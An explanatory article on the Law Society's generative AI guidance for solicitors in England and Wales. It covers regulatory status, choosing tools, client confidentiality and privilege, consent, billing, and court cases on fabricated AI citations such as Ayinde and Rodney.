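# The Law Society of England and Wales's guidance on generative AI for solicitors

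## What the guidance is, what force it has and how it has changed

The Law Society's *Generative AI – the essentials* is a guide for solicitors in England and Wales who use or are considering generative AI. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text, images or other material from patterns learned in training data. The Law Society, the professional body that represents solicitors, first published the guide in November 2023 and has revised it several times. On 21 October 2026 it added a longer practice note, "Using artificial intelligence in legal practice", and it has since revised the guide again to match the note.

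Together, the two documents cover how a law firm should choose an AI tool, decide what client information to enter, inform and charge the client, check the output and supervise the people who use the tool. The rules come from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), not from these documents. The SRA issued its own warning about AI in August 2026.

### Who advises and who disciplines

The Law Society once both regulated and represented solicitors, and it is still formally their regulator. A decision notice on the SRA's rules from the Legal Services Board (2018), which oversees the legal regulators, describes the Law Society as an "approved regulator" that has delegated its regulatory functions to its regulatory arm, the SRA. *Law Society of England and Wales Tax Committee*, from the legal publisher LexisNexis, describes how the two divide their work. The SRA writes the professional rules,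 maintains the roll of solicitors, issues practising certificates and takes enforcement action. The Law Society represents solicitors, trains them, argues for law reform and issues practice guidance.

A solicitor who departs from the Law Society's advice on AI does not commit misconduct by that alone. Misconduct means breaching the SRA's Principles, such as the duties to act with integrity and in each client's best interests, or its two Codes of Conduct, one for individual solicitors and one for firms. Much of the guide restates these rules, and those parts are binding because the SRA's rules are. For example, the statement that misleading a court is a breach even without dishonesty comes from paragraph 1.4 of the Code, while the suggestion that a firm record its prompts if the tool keeps no history is the Law Society's advice. Rules and advice often appear close together, so readers have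 to check where each statement comes from.

The Law Society sets out the official status of its practice notes in standard wording. Its *Solicitors offering legal services to the public from unregulated entities* (2019) describes a practice note as the Law Society's view of good practice in a particular area, and not the only standard a solicitor can follow. Solicitors need not follow it, but doing so will make it easier to justify their conduct to an oversight body. A practice note is not legal advice, does not necessarily provide a defence to a complaint of misconduct or poor service, and creates no legal liability for the Law Society. The wording has been stable. A shorter form appears in the Law Society's *Providing services and taking on roles outside your practice as a solicitor* (2021), and Local Government Lawyer's *Law Society issues practice note on Mazur and the conduct of litigation*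 quotes nearly the full text from a more recent note on who may conduct court cases.

The 2019 note also defines "must", "should" and "may". "Must" refers to a requirement of legislation or of the SRA's rules. "Should" refers to what the Law Society considers good practice in most situations; a solicitor can take a different approach but ought to be able to justify it to an oversight body. "May" introduces options. If the AI practice note uses "should" in the same sense, a firm can depart from its advice if it has a reason to.

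On the Law Society's reasoning, non-binding guidance can also carry weight in a negligence claim by helping to show what a competent solicitor would have done. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said that lawyers and other professionals could face negligence claims for *not* using AI. Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reports that the Law Society answered in its practice note that this would depend on whether professional regulations or guidance, or a court's own assessment, suggested that a comparable reasonable professional would have used it. The Law Society added that neither it nor the SRA has guidance on when solicitors should use AI, and that none is planned.

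The Law Society claims less for the guide than for a practice note. It calls it a primer, particularly for small and medium-sized firms, says that parts will also suit in-house solicitors, and states that the guide is not legal advice.

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), published on 17 August, has more force than either Law Society document. It is a warning notice that applies to every firm and individual the SRA regulates. The SRA says it will take the notice into account when exercising its regulatory functions, and that solicitors who fail to have "proper regard" to it risk disciplinary action. But the notice adds no new rule. The SRA sets standards and leaves firms to decide how to meet them, so it ties its concerns about AI to duties already in the Codes: to give competent service (paragraph 3.2), to remain accountable for the work of people one supervises (3.5) and to keep clients' affairs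 confidential (6.3). Any charge would presumably rest on one of those paragraphs, and the notice would make it hard for the solicitor to claim not to have known how that paragraph applies to AI.

The SRA lists the Law Society's guide at the end of the notice as a source of further information, alongside material from the Bar Standards Board, the data protection regulator and the judiciary. A solicitor could reasonably cite this listing as a reason for having relied on the guide, but the SRA does not promise that following it will be enough.

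### The terms, and some trouble with them

A large language model is the technology behind tools that write text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, from which it learns to predict how characters, words and sentences go together. A hallucination is false output presented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. A model composes its answer from statistical patterns, so it can easily produce a plausible name for such a case. According to the current glossary, generative AI systems are not search engines or databases, a point absent from the June 2026 version. The current glossary also includes a warning that the same prompt may produce different answers on different occasions.

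The guidance on whether AI tools are trained on user input is harder to follow. The Law Society writes that a generative AI tool usually works from a fixed body of data and "cannot automatically be trained" on what its users type in. But the June 2026 text of its *Generative AI* also warns that agreements with AI companies may allow the vendor to reuse input data to refine its system, and its checklist tells firms to find out whether a tool serves as a training model for third parties.

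These statements are compatible. Typing a prompt does not ordinarily change the underlying model immediately, but the vendor can store the prompt and use it in later training. Only the word "automatically" marks this distinction, and a solicitor reading quickly could easily take the sentence as an assurance that nothing entered will ever be used for training. The SRA's notice gives the safer account that, depending on the provider's terms, settings and technical design, the system may store what a user enters, or the provider may use it to improve the tool. The sentence about training was still in the guide in late November 2026.

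The guide has also used "input data" inconsistently. In the June 2026 version, the glossary defined it as the data used to train a system, but the advice on confidentiality used it for what the solicitor types in. The current glossary calls the material used to train the system "training data" and what the user supplies "input data". However, the passage explaining what generative AI is still uses "input data" to mean training data. The current glossary's definition is the one to use when applying the guide's advice on what to keep out of a chatbot.

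Some of the rest is out of date. To show how the profession regards generative AI, the Law Society still cites a LexisNexis survey in which 95% of more than 1,000 UK lawyers and legal professionals expected it to have a noticeable impact on the law. In a news release of 24 March 2026, however, the Law Society (2026) stated that most firms and solicitors now use AI for routine tasks such as drafting documents and analysing case materials.

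The guide also repeats an April 2026 finding that there is no evidence of agentic AI in use in legal practice. The current glossary uses "agentic AI" only for systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps with a high level of autonomy. It separately defines "AI agents", which work on narrower tasks under human direction. Under these definitions, the April finding does not rule out law firms using AI agents.

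### What the guide contains

The guide opens with the glossary, a list of risks and the checklist. It explains the technology and its uses in legal work, then covers solicitors' professional obligations. The June 2026 text continues with a long section on risk management, including vendor contracts, intellectual property, data protection, cyber security and ethics. The final parts answer three common questions and give small and medium-sized firms an overview of the stages of using a tool, from first enquiries to abandoning it.

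The checklist is the part most likely to be pinned to a wall. It has fourteen points, which the Law Society does not arrange by stage of work. One of them turns on whether a tool is a "closed system", meaning one that keeps what users enter within the firm's control and does not use it to train models for others. Sorted by stage, the points are:

| Stage | What the checklist asks of the firm |
|---|---|
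| Choosing a tool | Define its purpose, its use cases and the outcome wanted. Review the vendor's data management, security and standards regularly. Establish who has rights over prompts, training data and outputs. Find out whether the tool is a closed system. Establish the position on liability and insurance. |
| Entering information | Consider what data is likely to go in, and whether it is appropriate to enter it. |
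| Dealing with the client | Discuss expectations, and communicate clearly about the use of generative AI in the work. |
| Checking the output | Review it for accuracy and bias. Keep a record of inputs, outputs and errors if the tool does not. |
| Throughout | Follow the SRA's rules, guidance from regulators and courts, and the firm's own policies. Manage the risks to confidentiality, intellectual property, data protection, cyber security, equality and ethics. |

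The guidance concentrates on buying AI tools. For help with that, the Law Society refers readers to a separate guide on buying technology, which it launched in March 2026. Neither charging nor supervision has its own point. The June text mentions pricing only as one word in a list of things for management to consider. On supervision, it cites the Code and advises firms to give staff protocols on the use of AI.

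Some points are also easier to carry out than others. Tim Heywood, a partner at the law firm gunnercooke and a member of the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, discussed the original version in *Generative AI* (Heywood, 2023). He wrote that a firm can carry out some of the actions by itself, but others depend heavily on its ability to negotiate with the provider, and the big technology companies are not keen to negotiate their standard terms. Small firms, for whom the Law Society mainly wrote the guidance, have the least bargaining power.

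### From November 2023 to November 2026

Heywood's article, dated 6 December 2023, also describes the first version of the guidance. That version defined generative AI in almost the same words as the June 2026 text and covered the same main risks: infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of confidential information, data protection, cyber security, bias, reputation and ethics. It already had a checklist, which covered the purpose of the tool, assurances from the provider, security standards, accuracy and rights in the outputs. Heywood described the intended readers as professionals who are not at the forefront of technology but want to understand it a little better. This core has changed little in three years, and most of what the Law Society has added concerns outside events.

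In September 2025 the Law Society added the court rulings on fake citations to the guidance, mainly the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde*, and updated its account of government policy. By summer 2026 that account covered the 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the EU's AI Act of 2024 and the UK government's AI opportunities plan of January 2025, and the Law Society concluded that no UK legislation on AI was planned.

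The June 2026 revision added *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, a case from April in which a judge referred two solicitors to the SRA over court documents prepared with AI. It also covered "vibe-coded" legal software, which people build by describing to an AI tool what the program should do. The Law Society warned that such software may work and still put data protection and security at risk. The revision also mentioned a consultation on AI in court documents, opened in February by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure.

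In this revision, the Law Society misnamed the leading case in the section telling solicitors to verify every citation. It wrote *Ayinde v London Borough of Hackney* instead of Haringey. The current text has the correct name.

The June text also made two statements about the SRA that were out of date by the end of the summer. It said that the SRA had no specific guidance on using generative AI, or on disclosing that use, in client care, and that neither the SRA nor the courts service had any guidance on AI in court documents. In its response to the consultation, the Law Society had asked both bodies to fill the gap on court documents. The SRA announced an update to its supervision guidance on 12 June, and the legal weekly New Law Journal reported that the changes dealt with the use of AI. The warning notice followed in August, with a long passage on false citations in court documents and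 another on client confidentiality.

The SRA's notice made the statement about court documents out of date, as far as the SRA is concerned, and most of the statement about use. It did not make the part about disclosure out of date, because the SRA did not say in the notice when a solicitor must tell a client that AI was used in the work.

The October practice note gives advice on that question and on consent and charging. Its central message, according to Rose and Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*, is that solicitors remain accountable for work they produce with AI. The Law Society kept the guide in place when it published the note. By late November it had rewritten the guide's glossary to follow the note's definitions and added a citation of the SRA's warning notice, a summary of the Civil Justice Council's final report of October 2026, and a direct instruction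 to have AI-generated code reviewed and tested before a firm uses it for legal purposes.

The Law Society made these additions mostly by inserting new paragraphs and leaving the old ones in place. The guidance now explains vibe-coding twice in a row. The June text also said that generative AI cannot check its own accuracy, and the next sentence said that developers had built checking tools "to counteract this". The Law Society has since inserted a reminder between those two sentences that solicitors remain responsible for verifying the final output, so "this" now refers to the solicitor's responsibility instead of the AI's inability to check its accuracy.

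## Choosing a tool, protecting client information and telling the client

In the June 2026 text of its guide, the Law Society advises firms to define an AI tool's purpose, write down their requirements and agree on what a good result would look like before they look at any products. It expects that this may take extensive internal discussion. It also advises them to check whether software they already have would do the job.

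### Testing and buying

The firm should then look widely at the market and try to get free demonstrations from several providers. Providers choose the scenarios they show, so the Law Society advises firms to judge a tool against their own objectives and to ask what evidence and benchmarks support the provider's claims. Ideally, the firm then runs a trial, preferably isolated from its other systems.

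As a general rule, firms should not test a tool on personal data or confidential client information. The Law Society tells them to "always create and use fictional data." This protects clients but makes the test less realistic, because invented contracts are usually tidier than real ones. A tool that works on a specimen lease may fail on a bad scan with handwritten amendments. Firms can reduce the problem by adding such defects to their test documents. For data used to train a tool, the guide's lifecycle list for small firms is a little looser and suggests considering anonymised data. Anonymised data protects clients less, because the facts of a case can identify a client even after the firm has removed the name.

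The Law Society's *Buying new technology* is a separate guide to the purchase, particularly for firms with no procurement process of their own. It includes templates for assessing needs, briefing and interviewing suppliers, and assessing risks. In the April 2026 version, the Law Society warns that the process is likely to take weeks, not days. It tells firms to involve staff early, look for reports of data breaches involving the product, and clarify whether the supplier uses subcontractors and who is liable for their work. The current version is dated 20 November 2026, according to the Law Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech* page.

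The question about subcontractors matters especially for AI because many legal AI products run on another company's model. The Law Society warns in its generative AI guide that file names, document authorship and other metadata may reach that company as well as the firm's vendor.

Some of the advice on buying is hard to reconcile with the advice on confidentiality. *Buying new technology* advises against software that needs local installation, because cloud services are likely to replace it. But locally installed software can keep client data on the firm's own machines, and the Law Society is most open to the use of confidential data in tools contained within the firm. A firm with very sensitive work could reasonably choose locally installed software.

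### Liability, insurance and leaving

Providers often give only limited warranties, and the Law Society tells firms to negotiate warranties, indemnities and limits on liability. A small firm may be unable to change standard terms, but it can still read them and choose another product. *Lawtech and Ethics Principles* (2021), an earlier, non-mandatory Law Society paper on legal technology, includes a model buying process. It warns that providers frequently exclude liability for losses when their service fails, and recommends requiring them by contract to carry enough insurance to cover their liabilities.

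Under the lifecycle list, a firm should also ask its own insurer whether its existing policy covers use of the tool. This is the more urgent of the two insurance questions for a firm that has accepted a provider's standard terms. If those terms exclude the provider's liability and a client sues over bad advice, the firm will have to rely on its own policy.

The Law Society also advises agreeing a fixed price, because some vendors charge for computation on top of the licence. It suggests that small firms consider buying together.

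Before signing with a vendor, firms should plan how they will end the contract. The vendor may go out of business, or the tool may stop meeting the firm's needs, and the firm will then want its data back and the vendor's copies deleted. The 2021 paper advises defining these requirements early in the negotiations. But if the vendor has already trained a model on the firm's data, deleting the stored files will not remove what the model learned from them, so the firm has to address that risk at the start, in the terms on data reuse.

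### Who owns prompts and outputs

The Law Society tells firms to establish who owns what they type into a tool and what it produces. Some agreements let the provider reuse inputs, and some leave the provider owning the output, which could include a letter of advice the firm sends to a client. The Law Society says such clauses must not compromise confidentiality or conflict with professional standards on the ownership and control of legal advice.

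A vendor can agree that the firm owns every prompt and still take a licence to use those prompts for product development. A solicitor who reads only the ownership clause may miss the licence, which matters more to the client.

Developers often train models on text collected from websites, and the Law Society warns that output recognisably like a protected work may infringe copyright. It suggests that firms ask vendors which datasets they used and how they acquired them, and that firms block AI companies' software from copying their websites. Blocking protects a firm's own articles but does not help if the firm's tool reproduces someone else's text. An indemnity from the vendor would help more in that case, if the firm can get one.

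### What to keep out of the tool

The guide's firmest advice on confidentiality is that solicitors should put no confidential data into free online services where the firm has no relationship with the vendor beyond using the product. According to the 2021 paper, one reason for caution is that a "free" service may make its money by processing data about the firm and its clients.

The Law Society is more permissive about a product that a vendor supplies or develops for a firm's internal use and that is contained solely within the firm's own environment. The firm may consider whether and how to enter confidential data into such a product, subject to the terms of use.

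Many products fall between these two cases, such as a paid subscription to a commercial chatbot that runs on the provider's servers under business terms. For these, the guide offers only a set of questions and its general advice not to enter confidential information, especially where the firm lacks direct control and oversight of the tool. Before sharing client data with an AI company, the firm should be able to say who is processing the data and where, how and where the company stores it, and who has access to it. The firm should also know what it will use the output for and whether another method would be more appropriate. These questions apply even when the data is not confidential, since data protection law covers personal data either way.

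Many AI companies are outside the UK, and data protection law restricts sending personal data abroad. The Law Society mentions this risk briefly and tells small firms to check the contract for where the data will go. The 2021 buying process goes further and calls for a data protection impact assessment, a structured review of the risks to the people whose data the firm holds.

The SRA's warning notice of August 2026 is more useful for the products in between, because its test does not depend on whether a tool is free or who built it. The SRA says that solicitors should enter client information only where appropriate contractual, technical and organisational safeguards are in place. They should satisfy themselves that:

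- the data stays within a secure environment;
- no unauthorised third party has access to it;
- the provider does not train models on it, except with explicit authorisation and where that is appropriate;
- nobody keeps it longer than necessary.

The SRA warns that paid tools, not just free ones, can fail this test. It also asks in-house solicitors to take particular care, because the tools their employers offer may not be designed for legal work.

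Lawyers need to check these points even when a tool is called a "closed system". The *Ethics Hub* of the Costs Lawyer Standards Board (CLSB), which regulates lawyers who specialise in legal costs, tells them to ask who can view the data in such a system, how long it is kept, whether it will be disclosed to a third party and whether it will be used for training. They should also know how the system protects the data and what happens after a breach.

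### The Upper Tribunal on ChatGPT and privilege

Careless use of AI may also endanger legal professional privilege, the client's right to keep communications with a lawyer from being disclosed. The SRA relies on the Upper Tribunal's immigration decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* [2026] UKUT 81 (IAC) for this point. According to the Law Gazette, the tribunal issued the decision to the parties on 17 November 2025 and published it on 19 February 2026.

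The privilege point came up incidentally at a hearing about a non-existent case that Tahir Mohammed, a solicitor who also worked as an immigration adviser, had cited in grounds of appeal. Mohammed told the judges that he had put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them. He had also uploaded decision letters from the Home Office, the government department responsible for immigration, to have them summarised for clients.

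The judges observed that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places the information on the internet in the public domain, and so breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They said that a lawyer who does this needs to tell the regulator and would be advised to consult the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. They added that "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot can summarise documents without these risks. The headnote, the summary at the top of the decision, is broader, covering any confidential documents, and firmer on one point, stating that the conduct should "in any event" be referred to the Information Commissioner.

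The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on what happens to privilege when someone puts privileged material into an AI tool. The Law Gazette thinks the reasoning applies generally. However, the tribunal had called the hearing to decide whether to refer Mohammed to a regulator over the false citation, and it did not need to rule on privilege to do that. The remark is a warning from experienced judges, but a later court could take a different view.

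A later court would have reason to reconsider the tribunal's remark, because it fits the technology poorly. "Open source" describes software whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs as a commercial service, is not open source. A firm can run an open-source model on its own computers without sending any data outside. A solicitor who applied the tribunal's labels literally would avoid this arrangement, which is one of the safest, and could trust any proprietary chatbot.

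Text typed into ChatGPT goes to the provider and is not published, and the terms determine what the provider may do with it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that many providers sell enterprise versions of their public tools, and that the data terms can differ significantly between the two. Enterprise terms generally leave the data with the customer and rule out using it to train models for others. Microsoft offers Copilot to both consumers and businesses, so a solicitor cannot tell from the product's name alone whether client data is safe.

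The remark about privilege is also too broad. A Home Office decision letter may well be confidential, but it would not ordinarily be privileged, because it is not a communication between lawyer and client. Mohammed's emails explaining the decisions are a much better example of privileged material. But law firms routinely pass privileged papers to translators and document hosts who have agreed to keep them confidential, and this does not by itself destroy privilege. An AI provider bound by similar terms looks much like those suppliers, unlike a consumer service that reserves the right to reuse what it receives.

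The Chancellor of the High Court, a senior judge, made a similar distinction in an April 2026 speech. According to the law firm Bates Wells, the Chancellor said that privilege was unlikely to attach to exchanges with public AI models, because they do not appear to be confidential, but that using a secure model was unlikely to affect privilege. The SRA is also more cautious than the tribunal. It says that using public tools in this way will "likely" breach confidentiality and that privilege "may" be permanently waived, and it does not repeat the assurance about Copilot.

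Solicitors should therefore keep client material out of consumer chatbots and check any other tool against the SRA's four safeguards. A solicitor who uploads a client's papers may have committed a data breach even if the papers remain privileged. Bates Wells notes that uploading personal data can count as a breach because the legal definition includes unauthorised disclosure.

### Telling the client and asking for consent

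The Law Society's 2021 principles were less definite about consent than the headline on Rose's report of them, which stated that solicitors must not use AI without clients' consent. The Law Society cited the American Bar Association's recommendation to obtain informed consent as useful context. Its own advice was to explain the technology to clients "if requested" and to engage with them from the outset about which parts of the work the firm might automate. It accepted that a client buying a house might not want to be consulted at all.

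The headline was still an understandable reading, because the Law Society repeated the American advice several times without saying whether it agreed. In one place, it also wrote that the discussion with the client "should include obtaining informed consent". Elsewhere in the paper, it defined "should" as best practice.

In the trade press, Artificial Lawyer's *Law Society Loses The Plot Over AI and Ethics* (2021) called the position absurd. It argued that lawyers took part at every stage of a document review and the software only helped them search. If machine learning required consent, lawyers would also have to tell clients about every Google search and spell check. This is a good argument against a rule covering everything called AI, but it is weaker against a rule about sending a client's papers to an outside company, because a spell checker on the lawyer's own computer doesn't send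 them anywhere.

In the generative AI guide, the Law Society advised solicitors and clients to decide together whether and how to use the tools, and said that clear communication prevents misunderstandings. A joint decision seems close to consent, though the guide did not explicitly ask for consent. The lifecycle list tells small firms only to communicate, "where appropriate", when and how they use AI, and does not explain when that is appropriate.

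The practice note of October 2026 gives a clearer answer. As Rose reports it, the Law Society now varies its advice according to the use:

| Use of AI | The Law Society's advice |
|---|---|
| Internal administration | Specific disclosure or consent may not be required. |
| Work within the firm's own secure systems, where the data does not train an AI system | This is not likely, of itself, to require informed consent. Being open about the use is likely to be the right approach. |
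| Interacting with clients, or giving them information or advice | Make sure clients understand where AI will be used in their matter. |
| Using client information in a way that could breach confidentiality, including to train AI | Specific client consent is likely to be required. |

This largely addresses the 2021 objection, because the need for consent now depends mainly on what happens to the client's information. It also fits the SRA's Code, which requires solicitors to keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. A firm that does not need consent must still have a lawful basis for using identifiable client data.

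The Law Society suggests that the client care letter, which sets out the terms of the work at the start, may be a suitable place to deal with consent. But a general sentence about "using technology to deliver our services" would hardly amount to specific consent to training a model on the client's documents. The Code also requires solicitors to give clients information in a way they can understand, so a firm relying on consent would do better to name the tool, the data and the purpose.

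The practice note also suggests asking clients to be open about any AI they use when dealing with their solicitor. This could help protect privilege, since clients can also paste a solicitor's advice into a public chatbot.

### Charging for work done with AI

The Law Society says in the practice note that a firm charging by time may bill only for time "actually and properly spent" and should not bill for the time the task would have taken without AI. The firm may charge for appropriately operating the tool, checking and revising the output, and applying professional judgement, if that is consistent with the client care letter.

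Suppose a solicitor charges £200 an hour and would need three hours to summarise a set of documents by hand, at a cost of £600. With an AI tool, the solicitor spends 20 minutes operating it and 40 minutes checking the summary, so the bill is £200. If the output were so poor that checking and correcting it took two hours and 40 minutes, the total would be three hours and the bill could properly be £600, although the client might question the decision to use the tool.

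Under this rule a firm can bill for checking, so it does not lose money by checking carefully. When the tool works well, the firm loses the other £400 and still pays for the software. It can try to recover the software cost through a separate AI or technology charge, but the Law Society says it must explain the charge clearly and agree it with the client in advance.

For publicly funded work, the same principle is a contractual requirement. The Legal Aid Agency, which pays for legal aid in England and Wales, reminds firms that they may claim only for work they actually and reasonably did, and that they need evidence to support the time claimed. The log of prompts and outputs that the Law Society recommends keeping could form part of that evidence.

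Hourly billing also does not settle how to price the solicitor's judgement. Hogan argued on the Law Society's communities site in July 2026 that, once AI can produce a sound draft in a fraction of the time, the client cannot honestly be paying just for the minutes spent prompting. A fixed fee is one way to charge for the result, and the practice note's rule on recorded time does not apply to fixed fees. The firm must still give the client the best possible information about the price, and a client who knows that AI will do much of the drafting may expect a lower price.

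## Checking the output and supervising its use

Solicitors may bill for time spent checking AI output, and they must check it when they use it in court documents. The Law Society tells them to take positive steps to ensure that everything they submit to a court, including court forms as well as legal arguments, is accurate and comes from genuine, verifiable sources. They must verify every citation of a law report, book or article, and should check AI-generated material against authoritative sources. They must also review the final version of each document, because a colleague or an AI tool may add an authority after an early draft has been checked.

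The Law Society also says that solicitors bear professional responsibility for the factual accuracy of witness statements and experts' reports. Taken literally, this standard is too demanding, because a solicitor cannot know whether a witness remembers an event correctly, and paragraph 2.2 of the SRA's Code forbids solicitors to influence the substance of evidence. They can still check that the statement records what the witness said and that the documents and sources it mentions exist.

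Several paragraphs of the Code apply to a false citation. Paragraph 1.4 forbids misleading the court, even without dishonesty. Paragraph 3.2 requires competent service, and a competent solicitor would have looked the case up. If a paralegal inserted the citation, the supervising solicitor is accountable under paragraph 3.5. In its warning notice, the SRA also lists the duties to put forward only properly arguable submissions (2.4) and not to waste the court's time (2.6). It expects solicitors to be sure that each case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. It warns that having relied on AI would not be a suitable defence.

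The duty not to mislead also covers letters to the court. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, called a hearing because two letters from the law firm Pinsent Masons contained misleading statements.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The leading judgment on false citations is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. The High Court heard the two cases together under its Hamid jurisdiction, its power to call lawyers to account for breaches of their duties to the court. Sharp (2025) gave the judgment of the court as President of the King's Bench Division.

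The Law Society had already misnamed the defendant as Hackney in the September 2025 version of its guide. Both that version and the June 2026 text also give the wrong date, May 2025. The court heard the cases on 23 May 2025 but gave judgment on 6 June. The wrong name may have come from the judiciary's website, where the page for an earlier order is titled *Alharoun -v- Qatar National Bank; and Ayinde -v- London Borough of Hackney* (2025). The order, *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), names Haringey. Opening the judgment would have revealed both mistakes.

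Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, wrote the grounds of claim for Haringey Law Centre, a charity. She cited five cases that do not exist. The citation number she gave for one belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. The grounds also stated that the council had to provide housing during the review, although the Housing Act allows this without requiring it.

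Nobody at the law centre checked the citations. Its solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, said that the centre relied on specialist barristers and did not routinely verify the cases they cited. The council's solicitor wrote in early February 2025 that the cases could not be found, and two weeks later that they did not exist. The centre's paralegal repeatedly asked Forey for copies and never got any. In March the centre sent the council a reply, drafted by Forey, that called the false citations "cosmetic errors". Amadigwe had approved it, asking only that "me" and "I" be changed to "we".

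Another High Court judge had already ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs. Sharp's court referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board and Amadigwe to the SRA, and found the paralegal blameless. Forey denied using AI tools for the research, but said AI summaries in search results might have played a part. The court thought Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and then untruthfully denied it, either of which would be contempt of court. It decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because Forey was so junior and there were questions about her training and supervision. It said this decision was not a precedent.

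*Ayinde* has become the standard example of AI misuse, although the court never established that AI had produced the five citations. The lawyers had a duty to check them whether or not it had.

*Al-Haroun* was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank and a related company. Of the 45 citations the claimant's side put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the passages quoted from them or did not support the argument. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done the research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it without checking. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application. The court took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the citations were false, because such a deception was bound to fail. It referred him to the SRA.

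### What a court can do

Sharp listed the court's powers over lawyers who breach their duties. The court can:

- criticise the lawyer publicly;
- make a costs order, including one that makes the lawyer pay for wasted costs;
- strike out the case;
- refer the lawyer to a regulator;
- start contempt proceedings, which can lead to up to two years in prison;
- refer the matter to the police, since deliberately placing false material before a court can amount to perverting the course of justice, with a maximum sentence of life.

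A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Negligence is not enough, so a careless solicitor is much more likely to face a referral to the SRA and a costs order than a finding of contempt. Sharp says public criticism alone will rarely be enough. The list of sanctions in the Law Society's June 2026 text leaves out costs orders, although a costs order was the only financial penalty in *Ayinde*.

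When choosing a sanction, the court considers whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. Forey had deleted the list of cases behind the grounds on a senior colleague's advice, so could not show it to the court. The Law Society recommends keeping a record of prompts and outputs. A firm with a good record can show the court where a false citation came from and who handled it afterwards.

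### Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop

Grimshaw (2026), in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, dealt with an appeal in a small claim about the return of goods. The claimant's solicitors, AML Legal, had filed grounds of appeal, a skeleton argument (a written outline of a party's case) and a three-page list of authorities. The opposing barrister noticed problems with the citations. Several features of the documents suggested that AI had produced them:

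- A reference to the evidence ended in the unfilled placeholder "[ref]".
- Comments in the text seemed to address a lawyer instead of the court, such as "your client was a litigant in person", meaning someone without a lawyer.
- The number given for a case called *C v C* belonged to a family case about disclosure, and AML Legal cited *C v C* for two different points.
- *Grace v Black Horse* had the wrong number in one document and the right one in another.
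- Two genuine cases appeared in support of points about summary judgment, but neither was relevant to the appeal.

Anyone reading the final versions carefully could have spotted the placeholder and the stray comments. Finding the wrong numbers required looking them up.

Mahmood Hussain, the solicitor responsible, explained that a paralegal had prepared the summaries with electronic research tools, including the research assistant in the firm's case management software. He accepted that the paralegal might have used AI. The summaries were meant to be working notes, but they went into the bundle of documents for the court after Hussain reviewed them without verifying the cases. Grimshaw did not determine which tool caused the errors, but a firm takes a risk if it skips checks because its software is made for lawyers.

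In its account of *Rodney*, the Law Society refers to citing cases "incorrectly or that do not exist". But Grimshaw concluded that all the cases seemed to exist, some under different citations, and that none was on point. A solicitor who checked only whether the cases existed would therefore have accepted them all.

Grimshaw found a "reckless disregard" for accuracy, not a deliberate attempt to mislead, and decided against contempt proceedings. But he referred both Hussain and the firm's director, Kossar Qureshi, to the SRA. Both said they had since read the SRA's and the Law Society's guidance. Each produced a certificate for an Open University course on generative AI, dated four days before the hearing. The Law Society's guide had been available for nearly two years when the firm filed the first of the documents.

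### An illustration: checking twelve authorities

Suppose a solicitor has used AI to draft a skeleton argument that cites 12 cases. The guide has no step-by-step procedure for checking them, but the errors in these judgments suggest what to look for:

| Question about each case | How to check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Search the National Archives database, the official Law Reports or a reputable legal publisher's database. | Forey cited five invented cases. |
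| Does the citation match? | Open the judgment at the number given. | The number for *C v C* led to a different case. |
| Does it support the point? | Read the relevant part of the judgment, not a summary. | No case in *Rodney* was on point. |
| Is any quotation exact? | Compare it with the judgment. | Real cases in *Al-Haroun* lacked the passages quoted. |
| Is it still good law? | Use a legal publisher's service that tracks later decisions. | A higher court may have overruled a genuine, correctly quoted case. |

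If each of the 12 cases in the document independently had a 2% chance of being wrong in some way, the chance of at least one error would be about 21.5% (1 − 0.98¹²). A spot check of three cases would help little, since there would still be about a 17% chance of an error among the other nine. Checking all 12 by a method that catches nine errors in ten would reduce the chance to about 2.4%.

The 2% figure is only an assumption. Real errors are not independent, since the same careless research often produces several, as in *Al-Haroun*. A solicitor who finds one false citation should therefore recheck everything from the same source. AML Legal withdrew its skeleton argument after the other side complained, but left the other two documents in the new appeal bundle.

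Asking an AI tool to check itself is no substitute for checking its output against an authoritative source, which Sharp called the critical safeguard. A tax tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the risk by, among other things, telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure and asking it about weaknesses in their case. Sharp did not think that these two steps materially reduced the risk. Cost is a poor excuse for skipping the check, because the National Archives website is free. Sharp pointed out that Forey could have searched it.

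### Supervising people and AI agents

Sharp concluded that guidance alone was "insufficient". She sent the judgment to the Law Society and the Bar Council and invited them to consider urgently what more to do. The court also called for practical measures from managing partners and other leaders of the profession, and warned that at future Hamid hearings it would inquire whether these leaders had met their responsibilities.

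The SRA sets out these responsibilities in its warning notice. AI has no legal personality, so the people using it remain accountable for the work. Supervisors must make sure the people they manage are competent and keep their knowledge up to date (paragraph 3.6). Under the separate Code for firms, a firm needs effective governance and controls (2.1) and an effective system for supervising clients' matters (4.4). Its managers share responsibility for compliance (8.1), and its compliance officer must take all reasonable steps to ensure the firm follows the rules (9.1).

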